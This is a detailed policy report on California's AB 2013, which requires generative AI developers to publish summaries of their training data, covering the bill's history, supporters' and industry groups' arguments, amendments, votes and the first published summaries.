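# The debate over California's AB 2013 on AI training data: Jacqui Irwin's case, her supporters and the industry response

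## What does AB 2013 require, and why did Jacqui Irwin propose it?

Assembly Bill 2013, or AB 2013, is a California law that requires anyone who builds generative AI for the public to publish a summary of the data used to train it. Generative AI systems, such as ChatGPT, produce new content, including text, images, audio and video. Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin introduced the bill on January 31, 2024, according to the legislative history in CalMatters' *AB 2013* (2024), and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 28. The law firm Perkins Coie, in its note *AB 2013*, counted it among 17 AI bills that Newsom signed within 30 days, during which he also vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047. Developers had until January 1, 2026 to post their first summaries. Elon Musk's company xAI has sued to block the law, and as of late November 2026 a federal appeals court had heard the case but not yet ruled.

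Irwin, a Democrat, is a former engineer who once troubleshot launches of the Navy's Trident II missiles. KQED's *The Legislature’s Top Expert on Tech is Taking on the Industry* says she later became, occasionally, the tech industry's "champion." TechNet, a lobbying group for technology companies, named her its legislator of the year in 2017 but opposed AB 2013 in 2024, as did nearly every other group representing the large tech companies.

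### What training data is, and why outsiders rarely see it

Training data is the material from which an AI model learns. A developer exposes the model to a very large number of examples, and the model's internal connections shift with each one until its outputs resemble those examples. *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), a staff analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explained this process to legislators in April 2024. It contrasted the "predictive" AI that Netflix uses to suggest shows, which learns from Netflix users' viewing habits, with a generative system like ChatGPT, which learns from the written contents of the internet.

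Anyone who wants to know what data a model was trained on has to ask the developer, because nobody can tell by inspecting the model. A spreadsheet keeps each entry in its own cell, but in a neural network, the staff wrote, every piece of training data influences every connection. They cited a report that GPT-4 had more than 1.7 trillion connections.

Developers have been reluctant to disclose what is in their training data. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), a staff analysis for a June hearing, quoted a *Harvard Data Science Review* article by Jack Hardinges and colleagues, who noted that OpenAI had declined to describe how it built the dataset for GPT-4, citing competition and safety. They also repeated a 2023 finding that many companies do not document their training data even internally, for fear of discovering personal information or copyrighted material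 in it. If that is right, AB 2013 is partly a record-keeping law, because developers must document their data before they can summarize it.

### Who must publish, and what

As enacted, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) defines a developer as any person, partnership, corporation, or state or local government agency that designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies an AI system for use by members of the public. The law applies regardless of the developer's size or whether users pay, so an individual who releases a free image generator to Californians has the same duty as Google. "Members of the public" excludes a company's affiliates and a hospital's medical staff, so a chatbot that a firm builds only for its sister companies falls outside the law.

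The law is less clear about businesses that adapt someone else's model, often by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. According to an Assembly analysis of the final amendments, which CalMatters reproduces, only the original developer of a system would have to disclose, even if a third party later fine-tuned it. But the statute's definition of a developer covers whoever "substantially modifies" a system, and it counts the results of fine-tuning as modifications. A staff summary seems unlikely to override that wording. The two may be compatible, because the statute limits the duty to data "used by the developer". A start-up that fine-tuned another company's model would then describe its own examples and leave the rest to the company that built the model.

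The statute also defines "training" more broadly than usual. It includes testing and validating, so the questions a developer uses to check a model count as training data, as do the web pages the model learned from.

The developer must post a "high-level summary" of all this data on its own website. The statute does not define that phrase, as Crowell & Moring pointed out to clients in *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025). It does list twelve topics that the summary must include. The table below groups them by subject and keeps the statute's numbering.

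| Subject | What the summary must include |
| --- | --- |
| Origin and rights | The sources or owners of the datasets (1); whether they include anything under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain (5); whether the developer purchased or licensed them (6) |
| Size and content | The number of data points, for which general ranges will do (3); the types of data points (4) |
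| People | Whether the datasets include personal information (7); whether they include aggregate consumer information (8) |
| Purpose and handling | How the datasets further the system's intended purpose (2); whether the developer cleaned, processed or otherwise modified them, and to what end (9); whether it used synthetic data generation (12) |
| Dates | When the collection took place, and whether it is still going on (10); when the developer first used the datasets (11) |

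AB 2013 uses the definition of personal information in the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's main privacy statute, which covers roughly anything that someone could reasonably link to a particular consumer or household. Aggregate consumer information describes a group, with individual identities removed. Synthetic data is artificial data that a developer generates from real "seed" data to share some of its statistical characteristics. When describing the types of data points, a developer must describe the labels if the data has them, or the data's general characteristics if it does not. The statute does not define a single data point. For a language model it might be a document, a sentence or a word, and the resulting totals would differ enormously.

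Six of the twelve topics begin with the word "whether," and a developer can answer most of those with a yes or a no, including whether the datasets contain copyrighted material or personal information. No topic expressly requires the developer to name the works or people concerned. An illustrator who wants to know if a model learned from a particular drawing may get a source and a collection period to follow up, as Popular AI (2026) observed in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly privacy committee in 2024, touched on the same limit at a later hearing that CalMatters transcribed. She credited Irwin's law with revealing whether copyrighted material had gone into the datasets, while presenting a further bill to notify copyright holders when their own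 work had been included.

Outsiders can probably learn the most from the first topic, the datasets' sources or owners, because once a developer names a public dataset, other people can examine it.

### Old systems, new versions and exemptions

AB 2013 required developers to post documentation about their training data by January 1, 2026 for generative AI systems released on or after January 1, 2022, including ChatGPT, which was first released in November 2022. Since the deadline, developers must post it before making each new system or substantial modification available to Californians. A substantial modification is a new version, release or other update that "materially changes" a system's functionality or performance. Retraining a model so that it writes much better code would qualify, but fixing a typo in a menu would not. The statute sets no threshold for what is material, so developers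 have to judge the cases in between themselves.

AB 2013 has three narrow exemptions. The first is for systems whose sole purpose is to help ensure security and integrity, a term from the privacy statute that covers detecting security incidents, resisting fraud and other illegal acts, and protecting people's physical safety. The second is for systems whose sole purpose is to operate aircraft in the national airspace. The third is for systems developed for national security, military or defense purposes and available only to a federal entity. A general chatbot that a bank uses to spot fraud is not exempt, because spotting fraud is not its sole purpose. A model that the Pentagon shares with ordinary subscribers is not exempt either, because it is not available only to a federal entity. The statute makes no exception for trade secrets, and much of the later dispute began with that omission.

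### Enforcement without a penalty clause

AB 2013 sets no fine and names no agency to enforce it. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noticed this in April 2024 and wrote that enforcement would likely proceed under California's Unfair Competition Law. That law prohibits unlawful business practices generally, so a violation of another law can be the basis of a case even if that other law sets no penalty.

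Legislators passed AB 2013 on the basis that it would cost the state nothing. But the governor's proposed budget for 2025–26 included one position and $340,000 for the state Department of Justice because of the law, falling to $329,000 a year afterward, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2025). The money was to come from the Unfair Competition Law Fund, which holds penalties from earlier cases and which the Attorney General can spend on investigating and prosecuting breaches of consumer protection law. The fund had a projected balance of $361.8 million. This was only a request, and in March 2025 the subcommittee's staff recommended that members hold it open. Still, it suggests the scale of enforcement the department had in mind, with one post for a law that applies to every developer of public generative AI in the state's market.

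### Irwin's argument

Irwin gave her reasons in a short statement that legislative staff reprinted unchanged from April to August 2024. In the California Senate Judiciary Committee's copy, she began by saying that AI had become nearly unavoidable in Californians' daily lives, but consumer confidence "has not grown at the same rapid pace as industry adoption." She wrote that people had valid questions about how companies create these systems and whether they are truly better than what they are meant to replace.

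Irwin argued that confidence in AI has to start "with the foundations," meaning the selection of training data. Documentation of that data, including any use of synthetic data to fill gaps, would let consumers judge whether they have confidence in a system, compare it with its competitors, or put measures in place to make up for its shortcomings.

This is a consumer protection argument, similar to the case for food labels, and its strength depends on who the consumer is. A hospital or an employer choosing between products might compare two summaries, then test the weaker product on the groups underrepresented in its data. Someone asking a chatbot for a recipe seems less likely to do that. The Assembly staff considered both kinds of consumer, writing of Californians who buy AI products for their businesses and who hand over sensitive personal information in exchange for services. Irwin also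 assumes in her statement that disclosure raises confidence. A summary that lists copyrighted books and personal information could just as easily lower it, although a consumer who trusts a system less for good reason has arguably benefited too.

Irwin also raised bias, which the statement does not mention, in a late May 2024 interview with CalMatters that KQED carried. She said her interest began at a meeting of the National Conference of State Legislatures, where a doctors' group was discussing the use of AI in dispensing medication. Companies did not have to disclose their training data, so it was unclear whether such systems had inherent biases. She compared the situation to a drug trial that enrolled only white suburban men. With AI medical devices, she said, "you really should know what is the group that it was trained on."

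A tool that recommends a dose from a patient's records is a good example of why training data matters, but the law as signed mostly doesn't cover such tools. Irwin's bill covered all AI when she gave the interview, but the Senate narrowed it to generative AI before Newsom signed it, and dosing tools are ordinarily predictive. Even a generative dosing tool would be exempt if its developer made it only for a hospital's medical staff.

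### What the committee staff added

California Senate Judiciary Committee staff made a broader case than Irwin did in her statement. They wrote that transparency about training data helps identify and mitigate bias, address hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), and expose privacy and copyright problems. On copyright, they could draw on reporting from that April in *The New York Times*, which described how OpenAI and Google transcribed YouTube videos to obtain text, possibly violating the creators' copyrights, and how managers at Meta discussed gathering copyrighted material from across the internet even if it meant lawsuits.

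Their case on hallucination is weak. They did not explain how a public summary would reduce false outputs, and knowing that a model trained on several trillion words of web text does little to help a reader predict its next mistake. The Assembly staff came closer to an explanation. They reminded members of the saying "Garbage in, garbage out" and said that large datasets are hard to categorize carefully, and that failing to organize them can lead to false or harmful outputs. They also warned about synthetic data. A model that learns from its own outputs can amplify its errors with each generation, which researchers call model collapse. In one experiment, the tenth model in such a chain responded to a prompt about historical English architecture with gibberish about jackrabbits. The twelfth topic at least lets a reader find out whether a developer used synthetic data, though the developer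 does not have to explain why.

The most concrete example in either analysis is LAION-5B, a widely used collection of images scraped from the web. Because the dataset was open to inspection, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory were able to identify 3,226 entries as suspected child sexual abuse material, and third parties later confirmed much of it. If a developer had listed LAION-5B as a source, readers of the Stanford study would have known to ask what the developer had removed before training.

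Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that developers could not remove a piece of data from a trained model without retraining the model from scratch, which had taken an estimated four to seven months for GPT-4. This difficulty is a reason to make developers disclose their choice of data, but it also limits what disclosure can achieve. AB 2013 requires publication before a model's release, by which time training is over. People who learn from a summary that a dataset contained their photographs are too late to keep them out of that model and can only object to their use in the next one.

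## What did supporters expect from disclosure, and what have the published summaries shown?

Labor, privacy and creators' groups supported AB 2013 in 2024, and other organizations defended it in court in 2026. Many of them described the summaries as a kind of product label, but they had different readers in mind, and some of those readers need more information than the law requires developers to publish.

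### Workers, artists and a pack of gum

In a letter that the California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted in June 2024, the California Labor Federation wrote that AI systems can help decide who gets hired and how employers rate workers' performance, while the people affected know nothing about the data behind those decisions. The federation wanted them to be able to find out whether their personal information might have been used as training data, how well the system was likely to work, and what its outputs were based on. It also hoped disclosure would expose training data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases."

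When the Senate narrowed the bill to generative AI, it removed much of what the federation had asked for, because the bill no longer covered conventional programs that score job applicants. An employer who pastes résumés into ChatGPT is using a covered system, but a summary of ChatGPT's training data would not tell an applicant much about bias. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues at Stanford (2026) worked out the least disclosure that each goal of transparency laws would need. They concluded that an auditor needs all of the training data, or a large random sample of it, to judge whether it represents a population. They added that a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, because developers can give extra weight to underrepresented examples during training.

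The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, sent a co-founder to testify in each house. According to the group, Rob Eleveld told the Assembly privacy committee that the requirements were "not heavy-handed" and that legislators should not repeat their inaction in the early years of social media. Jai Jaisimha brought a pack of gum to the Senate Judiciary Committee and said citizens knew more about what went into the gum than about what went into AI models.

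Jaisimha also tried to answer the trade secret objection in advance, according to the Transparency Coalition's *California’s Training Data Transparency Act moves to Senate floor*. He argued that generative models learn from largely the same data and differ because of the ingenuity that goes into training them, which the bill did not cover. He also asked why, if the data is such a secret, the industry insists on "loudly announcing every single licensing deal."

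Companies do publicize these deals. *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (Wu, 2025) reports that Mark Gray, OpenAI's copyright policy counsel, cited the company's contract with The Associated Press to California lawmakers in December 2025. But a company can announce one supplier without disclosing the rest of its training data. Jaisimha's other premise, that most models learn from the same data, is a problem for his own side. If it is true, the models' labels will look alike, and buyers will have little reason to prefer one product over another.

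Creators' groups also supported the bill, but with less public argument. The Senate committee's list of supporters in June 2024 included the Concept Art Association, along with Oakland Privacy and the California Democratic Party, but the committee printed no statement from the association. In September the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Authors Guild and the National Music Publishers Association signed a letter urging Newsom to approve the bill. Their members had an obvious interest in copyright, but the passages that the Transparency Coalition (2024) highlighted were about responsible development, innovation and individual privacy. The Dataset Providers Alliance, which represents companies that license data to AI developers, also signed. Those companies could gain if disclosure made it embarrassing for developers to use unlicensed data.

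### The policy case in the court briefs

In July 2026 supporters filed briefs with the federal appeals court hearing xAI's challenge. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which had endorsed the bill in 2024, filed one jointly with the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence and a number of AI researchers. According to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), they argued that undisclosed training data can hide personal information, illegal material, bias and "benchmark contamination." A benchmark is a standard set of test questions, and if those questions end up in the training data, a model can score well by recalling the answers, which misleads customers who compare products by score. The researchers wrote that nobody can reliably assess such problems "from model outputs alone."

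CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* also argues that removing certain material from training data is probably the best safeguard against people using AI to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that without transparency, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has removed it.

These are good reasons for wanting to know more about training data, but AB 2013 does not require developers to disclose most of what CAIDP wants to know. It counts test data as training data, yet none of its twelve topics covers whether test questions leaked into the material a model learned from. A developer must state whether it cleaned its datasets and why, but can do so without mentioning weapons research. In *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Tyler Johnston says he thinks companies should comply fully with the statute, but criticizes it for requiring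 the dates when datasets were first used while leaving out dangerous material and benchmark questions.

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed another brief, which eighteen other organizations, nine scholars and one individual signed. In *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, two LASST lawyers, Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), call the required summary the functional equivalent of an ingredient label. Like the Assembly staff in 2024, they cite the child sexual abuse material that outside researchers found in an open image dataset. They are also concerned about businesses that buy AI. AI hiring tools already face litigation, and a company using one cannot assess its own legal risk without knowing something about the training data. Financial professionals have a similar problem because they owe legal duties to their clients. In the brief, as summarized in the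 Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), LASST also argues that buyers know far less than sellers in a fast-moving, concentrated market, and presents disclosure as the "lightest touch" available to regulators.

Of the readers supporters had in mind, business customers seem the most likely to use a summary, because they have lawyers and procurement staff and can ask suppliers follow-up questions. The food label comparison is less reassuring than LASST suggests, however, because labels help only if somebody checks that they are accurate. Shen and colleagues cite random samples from 1994 in which the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. From 1998 to 2008, the agency won two court injunctions over misleading labels.

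The Open Markets Institute (2026), which campaigns against monopolies, joined a separate brief by the AI Coalition of Data Integrity. Its main concern was competition. The institute's Karina Montoya said that a handful of companies were becoming "the gatekeepers of the AI era" while insisting that the public should know as little as possible about their data. The institute expects basic disclosure to help reveal market concentration, copyright problems and bias.

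### What developers published

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all posted summaries by January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert. Two weeks later, another law firm, Goodwin, found only OpenAI's and Anthropic's in *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), and seems to have missed Google's. xAI also posted one, despite suing to block the law. Some smaller companies complied, including Inflection AI and the writing tool QuillBot. Neither Shen and colleagues nor Johnston mentions an AB 2013 summary from Meta, which is weak evidence that Meta has not posted one.

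OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is five short paragraphs long and covers all of the company's systems. Google wrote a similarly brief statement for everything from Ads to YouTube to Gemini. Anthropic went through the topics one by one, and Johnston considers its summary the most detailed, as do Shen and colleagues. The table compares OpenAI's wording with Anthropic's, as Goodwin and Johnston report it.

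| Topic | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sources | Publicly available data; data from partners; information from users, trainers and researchers; synthetic data | Web content from its own crawler; data from commercial providers and labeling services; content from users who opt in; internally generated data |
| Size | "trillions of tokens" | "billions of tokens" |
| Copyrighted material | "data that may be protected by copyright" | "may include material covered by third-party intellectual property rights" |
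| Personal information | "may include personal information" | Present "incidentally" in data from the internet |

Neither company names a single dataset. Popular AI notes that xAI also lists broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material, and Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) begins with "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets." The statute requires the "sources or owners" of the datasets, but "publicly available" describes who can access the data without identifying its source. Johnston says a reader might want to know, among other things, whether a model learned from every video on YouTube, from the pirate library Anna's Archive or from people's emails. A reader can't find out any of this from Anthropic's answer. A researcher who wanted to conduct an investigation like Stanford's of LAION-5B would not know which dataset to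 examine.

The size figures are vague, and they would mislead a consumer who used the summaries to compare competing systems, as Irwin hoped consumers would. Anyone comparing the two companies' figures for tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes, would conclude that Anthropic used perhaps a thousandth as much data as OpenAI, which is almost certainly wrong. Meta trained Llama 3, a model from 2024, on 15 trillion tokens. Johnston estimates that "billions" understates Anthropic's total by a factor of 10,000 to 1 million, though the Llama figure supports only the lower end of that range, and only if "billions" means a few billion.

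The developers mostly write that their datasets "may" include copyrighted material. Google writes that its datasets "may include or reference" protected material, which it uses "under applicable licenses or pursuant to law." QuillBot writes in *Does your training data include any data protected by copyright* that some public datasets "may include some protected text." The statute requires developers to say whether their datasets include protected data, and "may" leaves that unanswered. The hedge is also hard to justify, because copyright attaches to a work as soon as someone creates it, as Shen and colleagues point out, so any large collection of web pages will contain plenty of protected material.

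Johnston's most serious complaint is that Anthropic's summary omits two sources of books. Litigation has revealed that the company downloaded pirated collections, including Books3 and LibGen, and it faces a $1.5 billion settlement over claims about its training data. In 2024 it also hired Tom Turvey to obtain "all the books in the world" for scanning. Anthropic had to list these sources only if it used the books to develop a model released since 2022, which Johnston presumes but does not show.

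Google is the most direct about personal information, writing that some of its datasets "include aggregate consumer information and/or personal information," although "and/or" merges two topics that the statute treats separately. OpenAI tells users that they can opt out of having their content used for training and can ask the company to remove certain personal information from ChatGPT's responses. The worker the Labor Federation had in mind can learn from these summaries that developers may have used personal information, but not whether any of it was hers.

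AB 2013 might still have done some good if it had made developers investigate their own data. Johnston doubts that Anthropic did. He ran its summary through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, and Pangram classified all of it as AI-generated. The file's title also still began with "[DRAFT]." When Johnston asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for a deliberately vague summary for an imaginary AI lab, it produced several phrases nearly identical to those in Anthropic's summary. Much of such a document can therefore be written without knowing anything about a company's data. A company can reasonably use AI to write up facts that its staff have checked, and Johnston acknowledges that an outsider cannot tell what checking took place.

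Shen and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the vagueness. A detailed summary could help copyright holders or privacy regulators bring a case, while California's Unfair Competition Law caps civil penalties at $2,500 per violation. The state also hadn't told developers how much detail it wanted, and the Attorney General had issued no guidance by January, when Sokhansanj (2026) reviewed the first summaries in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* and found them general, especially OpenAI's. Goodwin expected other developers to model their summaries on these early examples.

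The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to fill in a standard template about their training data. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* compared eleven of the completed templates in July 2026. OpenAI, xAI and Meta each answered yes to all six types of source, including their own crawlers, user data and synthetic data. Google answered only three of the six questions. Developers report size by ticking one of three bands, which are crude. Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Muse Spark and a small open model with three billion parameters all fall in the top band, above 10 trillion tokens of text. The middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so a model in it could have been trained on billions of tokens or trillions.

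The European documents also cover particular models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers that model and later releases based on it, while Californians get one page for everything OpenAI makes. At least some companies can be more precise. Bria, which trains its image model only on commercially licensed pictures, reported 479 million images.

### An illustrator looks for her drawing

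Suppose an illustrator put a drawing on her own website in 2021 and wants to know whether OpenAI or xAI trained on it. She learns from OpenAI's summary that the company uses images and publicly available data, some of which may be under copyright, and that it has been collecting data since about 2018. Her drawing fits that description, but so does nearly every other picture on the open web. OpenAI does not explain how it collects public data or which sites it has visited, so she cannot tell from the summary whether it trained on her drawing.

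xAI's California summary offers her the same kind of lead, but she can get a little further with the company's European one. In xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5 update for Grok 4.6*, the company identifies its crawler as "xAI Web Crawler." If she keeps her website's access logs, she can search them for that name. A match would show that the crawler had visited, though xAI might have discarded the drawing before training. Finding no match would not settle the matter either, because xAI also obtained "licensed visual content" and "creator-sourced content" from third parties that it does not name.

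She could also ask Grok to reproduce the drawing. If it failed, she would still not know whether it had trained on the drawing, since a model can learn from a work without being able to reproduce it. She needs what Shen and colleagues call "membership access", which would let her submit the drawing and get a yes or no from the developer. Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires this, and she would have to trust the answer, because checking it would take access to the training data.

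In December 2025, OpenAI's Gray urged California lawmakers not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works were in a training set. AB 412, a bill that followed AB 2013, would require developers to identify the registered copyrighted works they used. It was before the state Senate in June 2026, according to Techdirt's *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026). It is unclear whether it passed before the session ended on August 31.

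## What did industry groups object to in 2024, and how far did the bill change?

Eleven organizations opposed AB 2013 when the California Senate Judiciary Committee heard it on June 25, 2024. Four represent technology companies: TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) and Chamber of Progress. The others were the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), the California Bankers Association, three insurance associations, the California Land Title Association and the Insights Association, which represents market researchers.

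Most of the industry groups were officially seeking changes to the bill rather than its defeat. In April eight groups, including CalChamber, TechNet, SIIA and the bankers, were registered as "oppose unless amended," meaning they would drop their opposition if legislators made the right changes. Only Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright.

### Why insurers and bankers cared

In June the bill still covered all AI, which it defined as any machine-based system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and infers from its input how to generate outputs. A coalition that included TechNet complained that the bill arguably captured "regression-based models and even the most rudimentary prediction models." Regression is an old statistical method that fits a formula to past cases. An insurer might use it to estimate a driver's chance of an accident from their age, mileage and record.

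None of the legislative analyses quotes an insurer or a banker, so this account of their motives is an inference, though it is the most likely explanation. It is less clear how far the bill would have covered them, because the duty to publish applied only to systems "made publicly available to Californians for use." An insurer that ran its pricing formula privately could have argued that it never made the formula available to anyone, but that would have been harder to argue if customers used the formula through an online quote tool.

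The coalition suggested fixing the definition by adding "operating with varying levels of autonomy," from the OECD's definition. The bill had contained nearly the same phrase since May 2, so the coalition seems to have been objecting to an older version. The phrase might not have helped much anyway, since a regression formula also infers outputs from inputs.

### Scope and wording

The coalition wanted the bill to cover only "high-risk" systems, arguing that disclosure for low-risk AI would burden businesses "for little to no benefit to the public." This would have exempted, for example, systems that only perform a narrow procedural task. That seems reasonable for a program that sorts invoices by date, but the limit would probably have excluded ChatGPT too, at least for most of its uses, because nobody built it for a particular high-stakes decision. The law would then have omitted the AI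 that most consumers use, even though Irwin wanted to raise consumers' confidence in AI.

The coalition also objected to the bill counting testing, validating and fine-tuning as "training". Staff of the Assembly privacy committee had some sympathy for this in April. They suggested that Irwin define training as exposing an AI to data to change how it turns inputs into outputs, and put test data in a separate clause. These changes would have made the bill tidier without reducing what developers had to disclose.

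Chamber of Progress objected to the words "but not be limited to," which came before the list of required topics. A developer could cover every listed topic and still not know whether it had done enough. The objection seems right, and deleting a few words could have resolved it. Oakland Privacy, which supported the bill, also wanted more clarity. It warned that without rules on format, developers might publish documents so technical that they would be "virtually useless to anyone but a highly trained engineer."

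### Trade secrets

At the April hearing, CalChamber's Ronak Daylami testified that the selection of data for a particular model "is itself proprietary," KQED reported. Two developers with access to the same internet can build quite different models if one filters out more junk or buys better medical texts. A rival that learned which sources worked could copy the choice without running the experiments behind it. Chamber of Progress similarly warned that disclosure could reveal business strategies even when a company had marked its datasets as protected intellectual property.

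The Assembly staff partly agreed. They wrote that the items the bill required developers to disclose might not be proprietary individually, but competitors could combine them to infer exactly what data a developer had used. At that point the bill required a description of "each dataset." The staff proposed a "high-level summary" of the datasets instead. The Assembly adopted this change, probably the bill's largest concession to secrecy, on May 2, before the Senate had considered the bill.

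CalChamber also questioned whether disclosure would help anyone, since a model trained on certain data will not necessarily perform well at a given task. That is a fair point, and Shen and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion about bias. But CalChamber wrote in the same letter that the selection of data is part of what differentiates providers. If so, disclosing it should tell a buyer something. Both claims can be true only if the information is useful to competitors but mostly not to customers. This is possible, because an engineer at a rival company can do more with a list of sources than someone choosing a chatbot.

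### Burden

SIIA said it supported transparency but called the bill burdensome, particularly for businesses that already answer to several regulators. It also warned of "consumer fatigue," in which people who see too many notices stop reading them. That worry is weak here because an AB 2013 summary is on a page that most visitors will never open, unlike a cookie banner, which interrupts everyone who visits a website.

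The burden is heavier for developers who did not collect their own data. Goodwin (2025) pointed out that models often combine data from many sources, some without clear records of origin or licensing. Developers who rely on other people's datasets may be unable to verify whether the data includes personal information. A start-up that downloads ten million images from a public collection cannot easily find out who owns each one.

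The summaries published since January are brief, partly because the large developers left questions unanswered. The short summaries suggest that compliance can be cheap, but they are little evidence of what it would cost those developers to answer the questions properly.

### From the June text to the law

Irwin's original version of the bill, from January 2024, required developers to disclose five facts about each dataset and make a statement on synthetic data. Her April 22 amendments increased the number of facts to eleven, adding copyright and personal information among other topics. Further amendments on June 17 narrowed the bill. They let developers give the number of data points in general ranges, exempted certain aircraft and defense systems, and removed a duty to make separate disclosures for datasets that a developer had merged.

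The table compares the June 17 version with the enacted law, based on the marked-up texts that CalMatters reproduces and the Senate committee's analysis.

| Provision | June 17, 2024 | As enacted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Systems covered | All AI | Generative AI |
| Release date | No cutoff | On or after January 1, 2022 |
| Missing records | For systems available before 2025, developers could use "reasonably available" information | No allowance |
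| Developer | Anyone who designs, codes or produces an AI system, or substantially modifies one "for use by a third party" | Anyone who does any of these "for use by members of the public" |
| Data points | A definition of each category, with the format and "sample values" | A description of the types |
| Cleaning and processing | A description, with the purpose | Whether there was any, with the purpose |
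| Dates of use | First and last, according to committee staff | First |
| Meaning of "train" | Includes testing, validating and fine-tuning | Unchanged |
| List of topics | Open-ended | Unchanged |

The Senate made most of these changes in floor amendments on August 19. Senate analysts wrote that the amendments "relax the documentation requirements on developers," but did not say who had asked for them.

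A sample value is an example from a dataset, such as one caption from a collection of pictures. Sample values were the only item that would have shown readers actual data. Removing them may be a smaller loss than it sounds, because developers could have chosen harmless examples, and real ones might have exposed personal information.

Readers probably lost more information through the new wording on data cleaning. The June version of the bill would have required a developer to describe what it did to its data, for instance that it deleted duplicate pages and filtered out pornography. Under the enacted law, the developer might say only that it processed the data to improve quality.

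Between May and August, legislators removed the requirement to disclose when a dataset was last used. The Senate committee's staff still included it when they described the June 17 text, but the marked-up versions suggest that the June amendments had already struck the words "and last." Of the changes to the bill, this one is most clearly connected to an industry complaint. In April the Assembly staff, citing the coalition's letter, wrote that developers of existing systems might have no record of when training on a particular dataset began and ended. The staff suggested a narrow exemption for those systems. Legislators instead dropped the last date for all developers and kept the first, which may be just as hard to reconstruct.

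The August text narrowed the definition of a developer by referring to members of the public instead of third parties. A company that adapts a model for a single corporate client is modifying it for a third party, but not clearly for members of the public. The August text also defined "substantial modification," which the June text had not.

The August amendments loosened the requirements for some older systems and tightened them for others. A model released in 2020 and never substantially updated no longer needed a summary. But developers of systems released from 2022 to 2024 lost an allowance in the June text that would have let them say they could not find the information and describe how they had searched. The final law has no equivalent, so it is stricter than the June version on this point, especially for developers who Goodwin thought might have trouble tracing their data.

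### What industry asked for and did not get

Legislators narrowed the bill to generative AI but never limited it to high-risk systems. In some cases, this excluded riskier systems while leaving less risky ones covered. For example, the law now covers a free app that draws birthday cards but not a conventional program that ranks job applicants, which can do a lot of harm.

Legislators also left the list of topics open. The enacted text has open-ended wording before the summary and before the twelve topics it must include. Legislators kept testing, validating and fine-tuning in the definition of "train," despite the Assembly staff's suggestion.

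CalChamber wrote that it was "heavily concerned" about the lack of protection for trade secrets, though it did not think Irwin intended to expose them. Legislators added no exemption, so developers have to rely on the vagueness of "high-level summary" to withhold details, and it is unclear how much they can leave out.

The coalition also wanted the law to apply only to AI developed after it took effect, and to rule out private lawsuits. Assembly staff saw no reason to exempt products that Californians were already using. They also thought a ban on private suits was unnecessary, because bills do not usually list the actions that people may not take. The law covers AI released up to four years before its first deadline and does not mention private suits. That omission may matter, because California's Unfair Competition Law lets people sue if they have lost money or property through an unlawful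 business practice.

### The votes

The Assembly privacy committee approved the bill 8 to 1 on April 30. The full Assembly passed it 56 to 8 on May 20, according to the roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), and Republicans cast all eight votes against it. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 10 to 1 on June 25.

After the August amendments, nobody voted against the bill. The Senate passed it on August 26 by 38 to 0, according to its official history, although a later Assembly analysis gives 39 to 0. That analysis lists Roger Niello, the only senator to vote no in committee, among the ayes. The Assembly agreed to the Senate's changes the next day by 75 to 0. The Transparency Coalition's *California approves Training Data Transparency Act, now on Gov. Newsom's desk* also gives the totals as 38 to 0 and 75 to 0.

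### Did any group drop its opposition?

On August 20, the day after the amendments, Senate analysts listed only Chamber of Progress, SIIA and TechNet as opponents. The insurers and bankers were no longer listed, which fits the idea that they had objected to the bill's coverage of ordinary prediction models. CalChamber and the Computer & Communications Industry Association were also missing from the list, but the text of the same analysis still described CalChamber as an opponent, so a group's absence doesn't prove that it had changed its position.

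In TechNet's *SB 942 (Becker)* (2024), a letter dated August 24, TechNet and other organizations said they were "proud to remove" their opposition to another bill, on identifying AI-generated content, citing amendments and a later start date. They do not appear to have sent a similar letter about AB 2013. SIIA remained opposed to AB 2013 unless legislators amended it further, still objecting that it applied retroactively and covered systems that were not high-risk.

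The Business Software Alliance (BSA), which was not on the June list, criticized the bill after it passed. In an August 28 statement, BSA (2024) said AB 2013 could force companies to disclose trade secrets and could discourage them from training on broader data, which helps protect against bias. A developer that fears copyright suits might use fewer sources if it had to name them all. But the effect would probably be small if the developer could describe them as "publicly available data."

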